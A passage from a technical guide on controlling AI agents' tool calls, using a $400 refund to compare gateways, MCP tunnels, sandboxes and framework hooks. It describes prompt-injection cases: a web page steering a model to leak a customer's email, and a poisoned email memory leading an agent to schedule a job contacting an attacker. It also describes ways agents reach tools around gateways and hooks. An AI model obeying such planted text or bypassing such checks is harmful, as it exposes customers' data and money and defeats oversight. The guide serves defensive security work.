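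The administrator chooses how often ChatGPT asks for permission. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists four levels. Under "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", ChatGPT asks before it issues the refund. "Allow low-risk actions" leaves the judgement to ChatGPT, which may ask about a higher-risk action or deny it. Under "Allow all actions", ChatGPT issues the refund without asking. That level is available only for some individual apps, not in the standard workspace-wide menu.

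The June 2026 whitepaper says in several places that a user must confirm every external write action. OpenAI's newer help pages say only that ChatGPT may ask, depending on permissions and context. An administrator should go by the newer description and check the settings. Even the strictest level asks the employee in the conversation to confirm, but the shop wants a supervisor to decide.

Parameter constraints most resemble a gateway's rules. An administrator can limit the values that a model may pass to a tool, and OpenAI enforces the limit. The whitepaper's examples constrain text fields, such as restricting an email tool to recipients at approved domains or a GitHub tool to the organization's own repositories, and none sets a numeric maximum. A text pattern that matches only the numbers up to 100 might work, but the shop would have to test it. ChatGPT also checks the constraints before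 it attempts a call, so it can explain the limit to the user. An agent that has this information might still propose four refunds of $100 each.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes separate controls for shared agents that run in the cloud, sometimes on a schedule. By default, a person must approve these agents' write actions, but the agent's builder can change that. Administrators can set parameter constraints for the whole workspace, and the builder's approval settings presumably don't remove them. When such an agent runs in Slack, it generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent or its builder, because Slack can't pause to log in each person who asks. The refund server would then receive the same identity for everybody in the channel, much as it did in Snap's first test of a central gateway.

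When Claude uses Research, a feature that searches many sources for the user, it can call connector tools without further approval, and Anthropic advises users to disable any tools that can write. If the employee leaves the refund tool on, a research task could in principle issue the $400 refund without her approval. ChatGPT's equivalent, deep research, can only read from custom apps.

Anthropic's policy for its public directory also requires connectors listed there to get a user's explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions in fields such as finance and medicine. The shop can't count on this requirement for a refund server that it connects privately.

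### Who may add a connector

On Claude's Team plan, only the organization's owners can add a custom connector, and each employee then connects to it individually. On the Enterprise plan, owners can also let other roles add connectors. Similarly, only administrators and owners can publish a custom connector to a whole ChatGPT workspace. After an administrator approves a custom server, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of its tool list. If the ticketing service later adds a refund tool, employees can't use it until an administrator reviews and publishes the update.

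These rules apply only inside the company's workspace. A person with an individual Claude plan can add a custom connector without asking anyone, so an employee could link her work account at the ticketing service to her private Claude account.

OpenAI partly addresses the same problem in ChatGPT. An Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to block new connections from accounts with the customer's email domain unless the employee is in an authorized workspace. The restriction covers a fixed list of apps, including Gmail, GitHub and Slack, and leaves existing connections in place. For any other service, the customer has to rely on that service to refuse the connection or revoke the token.

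### Web tools and leaks

Claude's domain lists and use limits apply to web tools, so they don't restrict refunds. They are meant to limit other harms, especially leaks. In an example from OpenAI, instructions hidden on a web page tell the model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address into a URL. When the model fetches that URL, whoever runs the site receives the email address, even though the lookup and fetch tools can only read data.

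Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lets Claude fetch only web addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results, not addresses Claude composes itself. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests a list of permitted domains for sensitive work. The `max_uses` setting caps the number of searches or fetches, which helps limit cost and the size of a leak, but a single request may be enough to reveal a customer's details.

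A domain list in the request protects the company only if the developer includes it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation also described a list for the whole organization, which individual requests could narrow but not widen. An organization-wide list is more useful to a security team because an application can't remove it.

OpenAI suggests splitting the work into two requests. The application first collects public facts in a request that has only web search, then passes the relevant ones to a second request that has only the internal customer database. The model never has private records and web access at the same time, so it can't put a customer's details into a web query.

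### Bringing the refund back to the gateway

The simplest solution is for the shop to declare `issue_refund` as an ordinary function, or client tool, in its API request instead of using the provider's MCP client for refunds. The model then returns a request for the refund, and the application sends it through its own MCP client to the gateway, which can hold it for the supervisor. Both providers' APIs support this, and Anthropic supplies helper functions that convert tools from the customer's MCP connection into Claude's tool format. The application has to manage the tool-call cycle and make another request to the model for each call, but the gateway receives the refund amount before any money moves.

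The shop can also give the provider the gateway's address instead of the refund server's. OpenAI or Anthropic then calls the gateway like any other remote MCP server, and the gateway applies its usual rules. Of the two options, only this one works for account-level connectors, because the employee's application doesn't include a client that belongs to the shop. The gateway must be reachable from the provider and authenticate each user. A supervisor may also take longer to answer than the provider waits for a result, so the gateway might have to return a "pending" result and complete the refund later.

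With either option, the refund server has to accept calls only from the gateway. Otherwise a developer can put the server's old address back into a request. If the payment processor runs its own public MCP server, the shop can't change that server, so it has to keep the processor's credentials out of employees' accounts and applications.

The providers' logs can help find calls that still bypass the gateway. OpenAI keeps records of API calls for 30 days if the application turns storage on, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. For eligible ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI exports app logs that can include a call's input and the app's response. It aims to have 99% of events in a log file within 30 minutes. It keeps the files for 30 days, so the shop has to download them regularly. Coverage varies by app, and a missing entry doesn't prove that no call took place.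 The shop can compare these logs with the payment processor's records, as it does with the gateway's log.

### When the provider is the safer place

Running a tool at the provider can also reduce risk. Suppose the support agent writes a short program to analyse a spreadsheet that a customer sent. On an employee's laptop, that program might read her SSH keys and saved logins, as an unrestricted local server can. In Anthropic's container, it can access only what is in the conversation and the container. If the code is malicious, it never runs on the company's machines, and if it escaped the container, it would reach Anthropic's infrastructure.

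The provider's sandbox may well be better isolated than a typical laptop, especially since Claude Code's own sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's descriptions of its server tools don't establish this, because they explain how the tools behave but include no measurements of how well the container resists attack. A company that already runs code in locked-down virtual machines may gain little from the provider's sandbox.

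Provider-run web tools have a similar advantage. Anthropic's servers fetch the page, so a hostile site never connects to the employee's computer. But the page's text still reaches the model and can contain instructions for it. App credentials kept with OpenAI are harder for such instructions to extract, because OpenAI doesn't put them into the model's input.

None of this would stop the $400 refund, which reaches the refund server as a valid call wherever the MCP client runs.

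The customer also gives up some control over its data. Anthropic's MCP connector isn't eligible for zero data retention, so Anthropic keeps tool definitions and results under its standard policy. OpenAI can keep a European customer's data in Europe only until it sends a call to an MCP server, after which the server operator's rules apply. A shop that has promised its customers European storage therefore has to check every server a developer names in a request.

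## Tunnels and self-hosted sandboxes that bring provider-run calls back inside

Many companies block outside traffic from the network where their tool gateway and tool servers run, so a provider can't call the gateway directly. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a tunnel that carries the provider's MCP calls into a private network over connections that the customer's side opens. Anthropic also began letting customers run its hosted agents' tools on their own machines. With either approach, a company can route provider-run calls through a gateway. But a tunnel can also connect directly to a tool server, in which case the calls bypass the gateway.

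### How OpenAI's tunnel carries a call

OpenAI announced its tunnel on May 19, 2026, according to Vaughan's *Secure MCP Tunnel* (2026). The customer runs a program called tunnel-client on a machine that can reach the private MCP server. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes how a call then travels:

1. An administrator creates a tunnel in OpenAI's settings and receives an identifier for it.
2. Someone in the customer's network starts tunnel-client with that identifier, an API key and the private server's address.
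3. tunnel-client sends OpenAI an HTTPS request asking for work. If there is none, OpenAI holds the request open for a while, a technique known as long polling.
4. ChatGPT, Codex or the Responses API sends an MCP message to an address that OpenAI hosts, and OpenAI puts the message in the tunnel's queue.
5. tunnel-client receives the message as the answer to its open request and forwards it to the private server.
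6. tunnel-client posts the server's response to OpenAI in another outgoing request.

The customer's firewall needs no rule for incoming traffic, because every connection starts inside the customer's network. Kurylenko (2026) explains in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* that OpenAI chose long polling because firewalls and company proxies already handle outgoing HTTPS. Long polling also lets tunnel-client collect only as many calls as it can process.

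In a request to the Responses API, the tunnel's identifier takes the place of the server's web address:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "refunds",
  "tunnel_id": "tunnel_0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef",
  "authorization": "<access token>",
  "require_approval": "never"
}
```

Each call has 120 seconds from entering OpenAI's queue to delivery of the final response, and progress messages don't extend the deadline. By default, OpenAI also limits each calling application to 600 requests a minute per tunnel, each message to 10 MiB, and each tunnel's queue to 1,000 waiting requests. Customers can ask for higher limits on traffic and the number of tunnels, but OpenAI doesn't mention a longer deadline.

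If tunnel-client stops, calls through the tunnel fail until it reconnects. The shop can therefore cut off these calls at any time without OpenAI's help.

### Anthropic's tunnel

Anthropic's design needs two programs in the customer's network. The first, cloudflared, is made by the network company Cloudflare. It opens a connection to Cloudflare's servers and keeps it open. The second, a proxy from Anthropic, decrypts each request and forwards it to a private server. Anthropic assigns the tunnel a domain, such as `abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`, and the customer chooses a subdomain for each server. The proxy uses the subdomain to route requests.

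Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that the tunnel's connection is outbound-only, but requests travel through it from Anthropic into the customer's network. A second layer of encryption runs from Anthropic to the proxy, so Cloudflare can't read the calls, though it can see their timing and volume. The proxy is the first place inside the network where a call is readable. Anthropic warns that anyone who stole both the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could impersonate the proxy and read the calls, including the OAuth tokens in them.

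According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Anthropic is responsible for sending an organization's Claude requests only to that organization's tunnels. This is better than opening the firewall to Anthropic's shared address range, which also admits calls from other Claude customers. But the tunnel doesn't authenticate anyone to the server behind it, so each server still needs its own OAuth check.

The tunnel works only with servers that use Streamable HTTP, so a local stdio server needs a gateway or bridge in front of it. In late November 2026, Anthropic offered its tunnels only as a research preview, by request and without any promise of uptime or continued support. A shop that sends refund calls through the tunnel needs a second route in case Anthropic changes or withdraws the feature.

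### Self-hosted sandboxes

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent for a customer, including the tool-call cycle, which Anthropic calls the agent loop. With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic still runs the loop, but the customer executes the tools. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a work queue much like OpenAI's. The customer runs a program called a worker, which claims a session from the queue, locally runs each tool call that Claude requests, and posts back the result.

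Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. The stored files do stay there, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. If the agent opens a customer list, the text it reads leaves the network.

On November 12, 2026, Anthropic added a third arrangement, in which the customer runs the entire service except the model (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). The table shows who runs each part.

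| | Anthropic's cloud sandbox | Self-hosted sandbox | Self-hosted Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or a cloud provider |
| Agent loop | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer |
| Shell and file tools | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer |
| Status in late November 2026 | Beta | Beta | Private beta |

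A self-hosted sandbox doesn't by itself bring MCP calls inside the shop's network. Anthropic treats the sandbox and the tunnel as independent, and a session in a self-hosted sandbox can still use public MCP servers. To bring the refund call inside, the shop can use a tunnel or wrap the refund tool as a custom tool that the worker serves. With a custom tool, the worker could pass the call to the gateway like any other MCP client in the network.

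But the worker also runs the agent's shell commands. If the sandbox has a network route to the refund server, the agent might call the server from the shell and skip the gateway, as the agents in Kodathala's test used their built-in tools to do. So the sandbox needs rules that limit its outgoing traffic (see the case on GitHub Agentic Workflows). Anthropic also tells customers to keep their Claude API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it there.

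With the fully self-hosted service, the shop probably needs no tunnel. Pogorelec reports in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) that a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credentials to MCP calls. Since the customer runs everything except the model, those calls presumably start in the customer's network and can go directly to the gateway. Anthropic's announcement says customers can also send model requests through their "own gateway", but that gateway is a model proxy, not a tool gateway.

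OpenAI's Agents API offers a comparable choice. OpenAI's *MCP connections* lists three ways an agent can connect to an MCP server: from OpenAI's infrastructure (the default for HTTP servers), from the session's own environment, or through a stdio process in that environment. A connection from the environment can reach the gateway without a tunnel if the environment has a route to it. A stdio process there would bypass the gateway in the same way as one on a laptop.

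### The $400 refund through a tunnel and a gateway

A tool gateway can stand between tunnel-client and the private servers. The shop gives tunnel-client the gateway's address in place of the refund server's:

```
ChatGPT
  → OpenAI's tunnel queue
      ⇄ tunnel-client                  (the shop's network starts here)
          → tool gateway
              → refund server → payment processor
```

A support employee asks ChatGPT to refund $400 for a broken appliance.

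1. The model requests `issue_refund`, and ChatGPT sends the `tools/call` message to the tunnel's queue with the employee's access token. The 120 seconds start.
2. tunnel-client collects the message and forwards it to the gateway.
3. The gateway verifies the token, finds that 400 exceeds 100 and notifies a supervisor.
4. The gateway immediately returns a result saying that refund request 5512 is pending. tunnel-client posts this to OpenAI, and ChatGPT tells the employee.
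5. Ten minutes later the supervisor approves. The gateway calls the refund server, which instructs the payment processor, and the $400 leaves the account.
6. When the employee asks again, ChatGPT calls a status tool through the same route and learns that the shop has paid.

The early answer in step 4 matters because few supervisors will reliably decide within two minutes, and a retry after a timeout could lead to a second refund. According to OpenAI, tunnel-client can enforce the response deadline on expired calls and late responses since version 0.0.11. Enforcing the deadline may not undo work the gateway has already started, so the gateway should also recognise a repeated request for the same order.

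### Which identity reaches the gateway

Several credentials take part in this refund, and only one of them can identify the employee.

tunnel-client's API key authenticates it to OpenAI and tells the gateway nothing. tunnel-client can also present a certificate to the gateway through mutual TLS. This proves that the call came through the approved tunnel, but it is the same certificate for every employee. The gateway has to learn who is asking from the access token that travels with the call.

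When a custom server in ChatGPT uses OAuth, this token can belong to the individual employee. In the Responses API, the application supplies the token. If it uses one service account for everybody, the gateway can't distinguish a supervisor's call from a trainee's. If the gateway doesn't require a token, it can establish only that a call came through the tunnel.

The token has to reach the gateway without reaching anyone else. OpenAI says version 0.0.14 of tunnel-client sends the headers it receives from a connector only to the configured MCP server and rejects redirects to other sites. Login can still fail if the company's authorization server is private, because the tunnel doesn't automatically make it reachable.

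Runlayer, which sells a tool gateway, documents the equivalent arrangement for Claude in *Anthropic MCP Tunnels*. Anthropic's proxy forwards every request to the gateway, which checks the user's OAuth login, applies its policies and writes the audit log. The proxy uses a dedicated hostname for the gateway, so the gateway can distinguish tunnel requests from direct ones. Runlayer recommends a single route from the proxy to the gateway, with the individual tools behind the gateway.

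Confirming that the tunnel has only that single route is also a good check for auditors. Anthropic explains that adding another server behind an existing Anthropic tunnel takes only a new route and a new connector. If the new route leads to the refund server instead of the gateway, the tunnel keeps working, but calls on that route skip the gateway's checks.

Anthropic has another option for Claude Tag, its agent for Slack channels. Claude Tag can present a short-lived identity token to a gateway that the customer runs, according to the *Claude.ai Documentation*. Claude Tag normally acts in channels under its own accounts, so customers using this option should check whether the token also names the person who made the request.

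### Calls that don't use the tunnel

A tunnel adds a route into the company's network but doesn't close any of the provider's other routes. Web searches and code that run on the provider's machines don't go through the tunnel, and neither do calls to public MCP servers. If a developer puts the payment processor's public server in the `server_url` field, OpenAI connects to it directly, even if the request also names a tunnel. The shop still has to control those requests with a model proxy, the provider's settings and its own handling of credentials.

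Some agent applications can't use the tunnel. Runlayer notes that Claude Code makes its own connections to MCP servers, outside Anthropic's tunnel, and needs a separate route to the gateway.

An approved OpenAI tunnel can also carry calls around the gateway. tunnel-client contains a small MCP server called Harpoon, which lets OpenAI's products call private web interfaces that haven't been wrapped as MCP tools. The customer registers each permitted address under a label, and callers can choose only from those labels. Kurylenko lists further limits on methods, response sizes, timeouts and redirects, but none on refund amounts. If someone registered the payment processor's refund interface as a Harpoon target, tunnel-client would call the processor directly, bypassing the gateway.

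tunnel-client can also serve several channels, each with its own MCP server. An auditor who finds the gateway's address in the configuration therefore has to check the other channels and Harpoon's targets as well.

### An unmanaged tunnel as a bypass path

Suppose the developer who wrote the local refund server for testing wants to use it from ChatGPT. She starts tunnel-client on her laptop, and it launches the refund server as a subprocess, as a desktop agent would. OpenAI intends this to be easy, and Kurylenko wants developers to connect a server on a laptop without waiting for a VPN or a firewall change. But a security team would often first hear about the server during that wait.

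| Question | Tunnel to the gateway | Tunnel to the local refund server |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the call? | OpenAI, for an employee | OpenAI, for anyone with access to the connection |
| Over what channel? | OpenAI's queue, then HTTP to the gateway and the refund server | OpenAI's queue, then a line on standard input |
| Where does it run? | On the official refund server | On the developer's laptop |
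| Whose credential does it use? | The employee's token, then the official server's payment key | The payment key on the laptop |
| Which component could refuse it? | OpenAI, a network rule, the gateway, the refund server or the payment processor | OpenAI, a network rule, the local refund server or the payment processor |

The tunnel removes stdio's main protection, because people elsewhere can now reach the server through OpenAI. Stdio messages have no headers, so the server also has no standard place to receive a caller's token, and it would issue every refund with the same payment key.

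A firewall that filters by hostname can't separate this traffic from ordinary use of OpenAI's models. By default, tunnel-client connects to `api.openai.com` on port 443, the same hostname that applications use for model requests. The shop can't block tunnels by hostname without also cutting off its own applications from the models.

The shop needs a rule for the path, the part of the web address after the hostname. OpenAI's guide gives the path as `/v1/tunnel/*`, but OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) says the client now uses `/v1/tunnels/` and older versions may still use the singular form. The rule has to cover both and exempt only the machine that runs the approved client. The path is encrypted, so whatever enforces the rule has to decrypt the traffic. A company that doesn't want to decrypt traffic on every laptop could block direct access to OpenAI and require a model proxy that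 forwards only model requests.

tunnel-client also identifies itself in its request headers, which helps with detection. But its code is open source, so anyone could change those headers, and the path is a firmer basis for blocking. Searching laptops for a process named tunnel-client isn't enough either. A developer can build the tunnel into a program written in Go, with the MCP server in the same process, and the program then needs neither an open port nor a subprocess.

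Anthropic's tunnel is easier to block because it uses port 7844 and a published range of Cloudflare addresses. An ordinary firewall rule can stop it without decrypting traffic, though the same rule may interrupt other Cloudflare tunnels that the company uses. On the Claude Enterprise plan, only an organization's owners can set one up. Other companies sell general-purpose tunnels that can give a private server a public address, and neither provider's rules affect those tunnels.

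### Who may create and run a tunnel

OpenAI separates the permission to create or edit a tunnel ("Tunnels Read + Manage") from the permission to run tunnel-client or select a tunnel in ChatGPT ("Tunnels Read + Use"). An administrator grants both permissions for a whole organization on OpenAI's developer platform. A workspace administrator separately controls the right to add custom MCP servers in ChatGPT. A tunnel works only in the organizations and workspaces associated with it.

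The "Use" permission gives more control than its name suggests, because the private server's address is in tunnel-client's local configuration and whoever runs the client decides which server receives the calls. OpenAI allows several clients to serve one tunnel, so a second client with the same tunnel identifier and a suitable key could presumably collect some of the refund calls and send them to a server without the gateway's checks. The shop should keep the production key on the approved machine and give employees "Use" only where they need it.

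These permissions apply only in organizations that the company manages. OpenAI's guide tells people with personal accounts to use their personal platform organization, where an employee can presumably grant herself any tunnel permission. A tunnel she creates there doesn't automatically appear in the company's ChatGPT workspace, but it can still serve her own account. On the company's network, the path rule would block it. On other networks, the shop has to make sure the laptop has no working payment key.

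### What OpenAI logs about a tunnel

OpenAI divides its records in a way that leaves no complete log of the calls a tunnel has carried:

- The platform's audit log records when somebody creates, changes or deletes a tunnel, as `tunnel.created`, `tunnel.updated` and `tunnel.deleted`.
- ChatGPT's compliance logs record the use of an app and the linking or unlinking of an account, whether or not the app uses a tunnel.
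- The tunnel itself adds no events to the compliance logs for its authentication, its polling or the individual requests it carries.

For a refund through ChatGPT, the shop can compare the app's log entry with the gateway's. A refund through the Responses API doesn't use a ChatGPT app, so the shop has to rely on the `mcp_call` record in the API's response, which its application must save. An alert on `tunnel.created` is an easy way to learn of new tunnels in the shop's own organization, but it doesn't show which private servers they connect to, because OpenAI never needs those servers' addresses.

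tunnel-client keeps local logs, but it doesn't record raw HTTP traffic by default. On Anthropic's side, the customer's cloudflared and proxy logs show how far a request got, and Anthropic says that if the proxy has no entry for a request, the request never arrived in the network. In both designs, the gateway is the best place to record the tool, its arguments and the decision. If the payment processor shows a refund that the gateway didn't log, the next place to look is the list of tunnels and the configuration of each client.

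## Functions and plugins that agent frameworks run in their own process

Agent frameworks are software libraries that run the tool-call cycle for a developer and let her register an ordinary function from her own program as a tool. When the model requests that tool, the framework calls the function in memory, without a server. The call never leaves the process, so an MCP gateway can't inspect it. The frameworks offer hooks, pieces of code that run around each tool call and can block it, but a hook runs in the same process as the code it checks.

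### How a function becomes a tool

The shop could build its support agent with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a framework for Python and TypeScript. Adapted from an example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the refund tool would look like this:

```ts
const issueRefund = tool({
  name: "issue_refund",
  description: "Refund a customer's order.",
  parameters: z.object({ orderId: z.string(), amount: z.number() }),
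  async execute({ orderId, amount }) {
    return await payments.refund(orderId, amount);
  },
});

const agent = new Agent({
  name: "Support agent",
  instructions: "Help customers with their orders.",
  tools: [issueRefund],
});

await run(agent, "Order A-2071 arrived broken. Refund the $400.");
```

Here `payments` stands for the payment processor's client library, which the application has loaded with the shop's key. The refund then takes these steps:

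1. The framework converts the tool's name, description and parameters into a schema and sends it to the model with the customer's message.
2. The model replies with the name `issue_refund` and the arguments.
3. The framework finds the tool with that name in the agent's list, checks the arguments against the schema and calls `execute`.
4. The client library sends the payment processor an HTTPS request with the shop's key, and the $400 leaves the account.
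5. The framework adds the function's return value to the conversation and calls the model again.

Step 3 is the whole tool call, and it produces no `tools/call` message. There is also no second process for a gateway to start and supervise, the way Docker's gateway does with a local stdio server.

| Question | The $400 refund |
|---|---|
| Who sends the call? | The framework, inside the support application |
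| Over what channel? | A function call in memory, then HTTPS to the payment processor |
| Where does it run? | In the application's own process |
| Whose credential does it use? | The payment key that the application holds |
| Which component could refuse it? | A framework hook, the function itself, a model proxy that filters replies, a network rule or the payment processor |

One way to bring provider-run refunds back to the gateway was to declare `issue_refund` as an ordinary function and have the application pass the call on. That version differs from this one only in the body of `execute`. The model receives the same schema in both versions, so a reviewer has to read the function's code to see whether its refunds go through the gateway.

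A model proxy has more control over these functions than over provider-run tools, because it could remove a $400 request from the model's reply before the function runs. It also relays the schema of every function an application offers to the model, which gives a security team a rough inventory of such tools.

### Hooks in current frameworks

The OpenAI Agents SDK has two controls that suit the refund tool. One is a tool guardrail, a check that the developer attaches to a particular function. Based on the code in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail for the shop's threshold could be:

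```ts
const refundLimit = defineToolInputGuardrail({
  name: "refund_limit",
  run: async ({ toolCall }) => {
    const { amount } = JSON.parse(toolCall.arguments);
    return amount <= 100
      ? ToolGuardrailFunctionOutputFactory.allow()
      : ToolGuardrailFunctionOutputFactory.rejectContent(
          "Refunds above $100 need a supervisor.");
  },
});
```

The framework runs a tool's input guardrail before the tool's `execute` function. If the guardrail rejects the call, the function doesn't run, and the model receives the guardrail's rejection message instead of a result. The guardrail can also throw an error. A tool's output guardrails run after the function, so they could hide the result of a $400 refund but not prevent the payment.

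The other control is approval. If the developer adds `needsApproval: true` to the tool, the run pauses before the refund and returns the pending call to the application. The application could approve refunds of up to $100 itself and send the others to a supervisor. It can also store the paused run and resume it later, so the supervisor doesn't face a deadline like the 120-second limit in OpenAI's tunnel.

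Tool guardrails apply only to functions. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of its guide to tools, lists functions separately from the tools that OpenAI hosts and from built-in tools that operate a computer, edit files or run shell commands. An agent with a local shell tool and access to the payment key could therefore issue the refund from the shell without triggering `refundLimit`. OpenAI recommends approvals for shell commands and file edits.

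The SDK also has agent-level guardrails, which are easy to mistake for checks on tools. The input guardrails examine only the user's input to the first agent in a workflow. By default they run at the same time as the model, so a tool may already have run by the time a guardrail rejects the input.

In LangChain, a developer gives functions to `create_agent` and can add middleware, code that the framework runs at set points in the agent's cycle. According to a page on Remote OpenClaw that reproduces LangChain's guidance for coding agents, the `wrap_tool_call` hook receives the request and a handler, and either calls the handler to let the tool run or returns early to stop it. Other LangChain middleware asks a person to approve, edit or reject calls to particular tools. LangGraph, the same company's lower-level framework, uses a similar wrapper.

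According to LangChain, a wrapper may call the tool more than once, for example to retry after an error, and may change the request each time. A retried refund could pay the customer twice, and a wrapper that runs after the shop's check could change the approved amount. The shop should therefore place its check as close to the tool as possible.

Microsoft Agent Framework works similarly. A Microsoft tutorial shows how to turn an ordinary C# function, `GetWeather`, into a tool with one call and pass it to the agent. Developers can add middleware to the agent to inspect or block function calls. Microsoft also lists "hosted" MCP tools, which the model provider's runtime calls, so middleware in the shop's process presumably can't intercept those calls. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's older framework, groups functions into plugins and refers to its hooks as "filters".

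Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also accepts ordinary functions as tools. A callback can run before a tool call, and if it returns a result, ADK uses that result instead of calling the function. ADK's plugins apply such callbacks to every agent that an application runs.

| Framework | In-process tools | What can stop a call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Functions wrapped with `tool()` | Tool guardrails and approvals |
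| LangChain and LangGraph | Functions passed to the agent or graph | Tool-call wrappers and approval middleware |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Functions in the agent's tool list | Middleware |
| Semantic Kernel | Functions grouped into plugins | Filters |
| Google ADK | Functions in the agent's tool list | Callbacks and plugins |

In all of these frameworks, the hook is part of the application's code, so a company with forty agents has forty programs in which somebody might forget or remove it. Microsoft describes enforcement across current approaches as "scattered" and "framework-specific", and has proposed the Agent Control Specification, a portable format for policies. A common format should make the forty configurations easier to review.

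### In-process MCP servers in Claude's Agent SDK

Claude's Agent SDK lets developers build applications on Claude Code. An application can bundle its functions into an MCP server of type `sdk`. Claude Code lists and calls these functions like other MCP tools, but the server is part of the application. It has no web address or launch command, so a company can't put a gateway in front of it as it would with a remote or stdio server.

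Claude Code normally runs three checks before it loads an MCP server. It combines the allowlists and denylists from its various settings, blocks the server if it matches the denylist, and then compares it with the allowlist. According to Anthropic, `sdk` servers skip all three. If the shop's developer wraps the refund function in an `sdk` server, a denylist entry for that server has no effect. (Claude Code makes other exceptions too, which the case on client policy covers.)

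This exception has some justification. Claude Code's lists identify a server by its address, its command or its name. An in-process server has only a name, and Anthropic warns that name entries are not a security control, because whoever configures a server chooses its name. The application could also run the refund function without registering it as a tool. To control in-process servers, the company has to control which applications its employees may install and who reviews the applications' code. However, an administrator who believes that the denylist covers every MCP server is mistaken.

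### Hooks as reference monitors

A hook has some advantages over a gateway. It receives the exact arguments just before the function runs, and it can use information that only the application has, such as which employee is logged in. It also adds almost no delay. But it falls short of all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

The framework can invoke the hook on every function call it dispatches, but not on calls the program makes itself. Suppose a developer adds a tool called `resolve_complaint`, which looks up an order, writes an apology and refunds the full price. The hook receives a request to resolve a complaint, with an order number and no amount. The tool then calls `payments.refund` directly, without going through the framework. A nightly job in the same program could call the payment library in the same way.

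In Python and JavaScript, code can usually replace other functions in the same process while it runs, including the hook. It can also read the payment key from memory or an environment variable, so a malicious library could contact the payment processor itself without tampering with the hook.

How much this matters depends on what the model can make the process do. If the agent has only a few fixed functions, the model can act only through requests to the framework, and a well-placed hook can check all of them. Most of this protection disappears if a tool runs code the model has written, or if the agent can install plugins from outside the company, because that code shares the hook's memory and credentials.

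The third requirement is that the monitor be small enough to verify. `refundLimit` is only a few lines long, but Anderson counted every program that runs without the check as part of the security apparatus. Here that means the framework, the application and all the libraries they load, so the shop would have to verify the whole process to be sure that no refund avoids the hook.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

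A company doesn't have to write its own hooks for each framework. In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection of packages with a policy engine that checks an agent's actions before they run. Developers write the rules in YAML or in the policy languages Rego or Cedar. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) reports more than 20 adapters that connect the engine to agent frameworks, including the ones above.

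The adapters use whatever each framework provides. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists middleware for Microsoft Agent Framework, a filter for Semantic Kernel, a wrapper for LangChain, hooks for the OpenAI Agents SDK and a plugin-style integration for ADK. An adapter that uses hooks can presumably check only the calls those hooks cover.

*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a loan agent with three tools, which check a credit score, look up rates and approve small loans. A middleware component permits only the first two. The model can still request a loan approval, but the middleware should refuse it. Siddique presents running this check in the same process, with no separate proxy, as a strength. This is a large part of why a policy check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but it also leaves the check exposed to everything else in that process.

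Microsoft's documentation page *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation. It recommends containers, network policies and access management underneath the toolkit to catch escape attempts. The description of an earlier version of the policy engine on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, states, "Agents run in the same process. For true isolation, run agents in containers."

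That warning is a reason for caution about some of the toolkit's own comparisons. The toolkit sorts agents into "rings" by how far it trusts them, and mosiddi likens a blocked agent to an ordinary program that tries to access an operating system's protected memory. But a processor enforces that boundary on every instruction, while the toolkit's rings restrict only actions submitted to the toolkit.

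The toolkit's defaults can also leave an agent unprotected. If nobody loads any policies, the engine allows every action, but the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". An error during a policy check does block the action. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a developer who registers a tool under an unexpected name can bypass rules that refer to the old name. Strict mode solves both problems by denying anything that no rule permits. The shop should use strict mode for refunds and run the toolkit's `agt audit` command to confirm which policies are loaded.

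The toolkit also doesn't track which keys or tokens an agent holds, so it can't withdraw the payment key when the agent moves on to a task that doesn't need it. Its log records attempts and decisions but not what happened afterwards, so the shop still has to compare the log with the payment processor's records to check what happened to the refund.

Companies can also run the toolkit as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's, which protects the policy engine's memory from the agent's code. But the sidecar doesn't yet intercept tool calls, so the agent's software has to request a decision before each one. Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* warns that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously for its owner, doesn't do this by itself. The sidecar therefore has the same weakness as Kodathala's gateway in its default mode, where a runtime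 can act without requesting a decision.

### Ten hooks, and the operations that escape them

Most of the hooks described so far check a tool's name and arguments. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, also track where the information behind a call came from. They focus on always-on agents such as OpenClaw, which combine messaging, memory, scheduling and shell access in one process. Hostile text can enter such an agent through one route, stay in its memory, and cause harm through another route weeks later.

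In Maloyan and Namiot's main example, an attacker emails a tip about a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address. An ordinary permission check would allow this because the request comes from the owner. In a small test, a model given the saved note and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content still requested the harmful job in 19 of 20 trials. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that the check must be outside the model.

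Their design has ten hooks. Five of them keep track of sources:

- when a message arrives
- when the agent writes to its memory
- when it retrieves something from memory
- when somebody creates or changes a skill, plugin or MCP server
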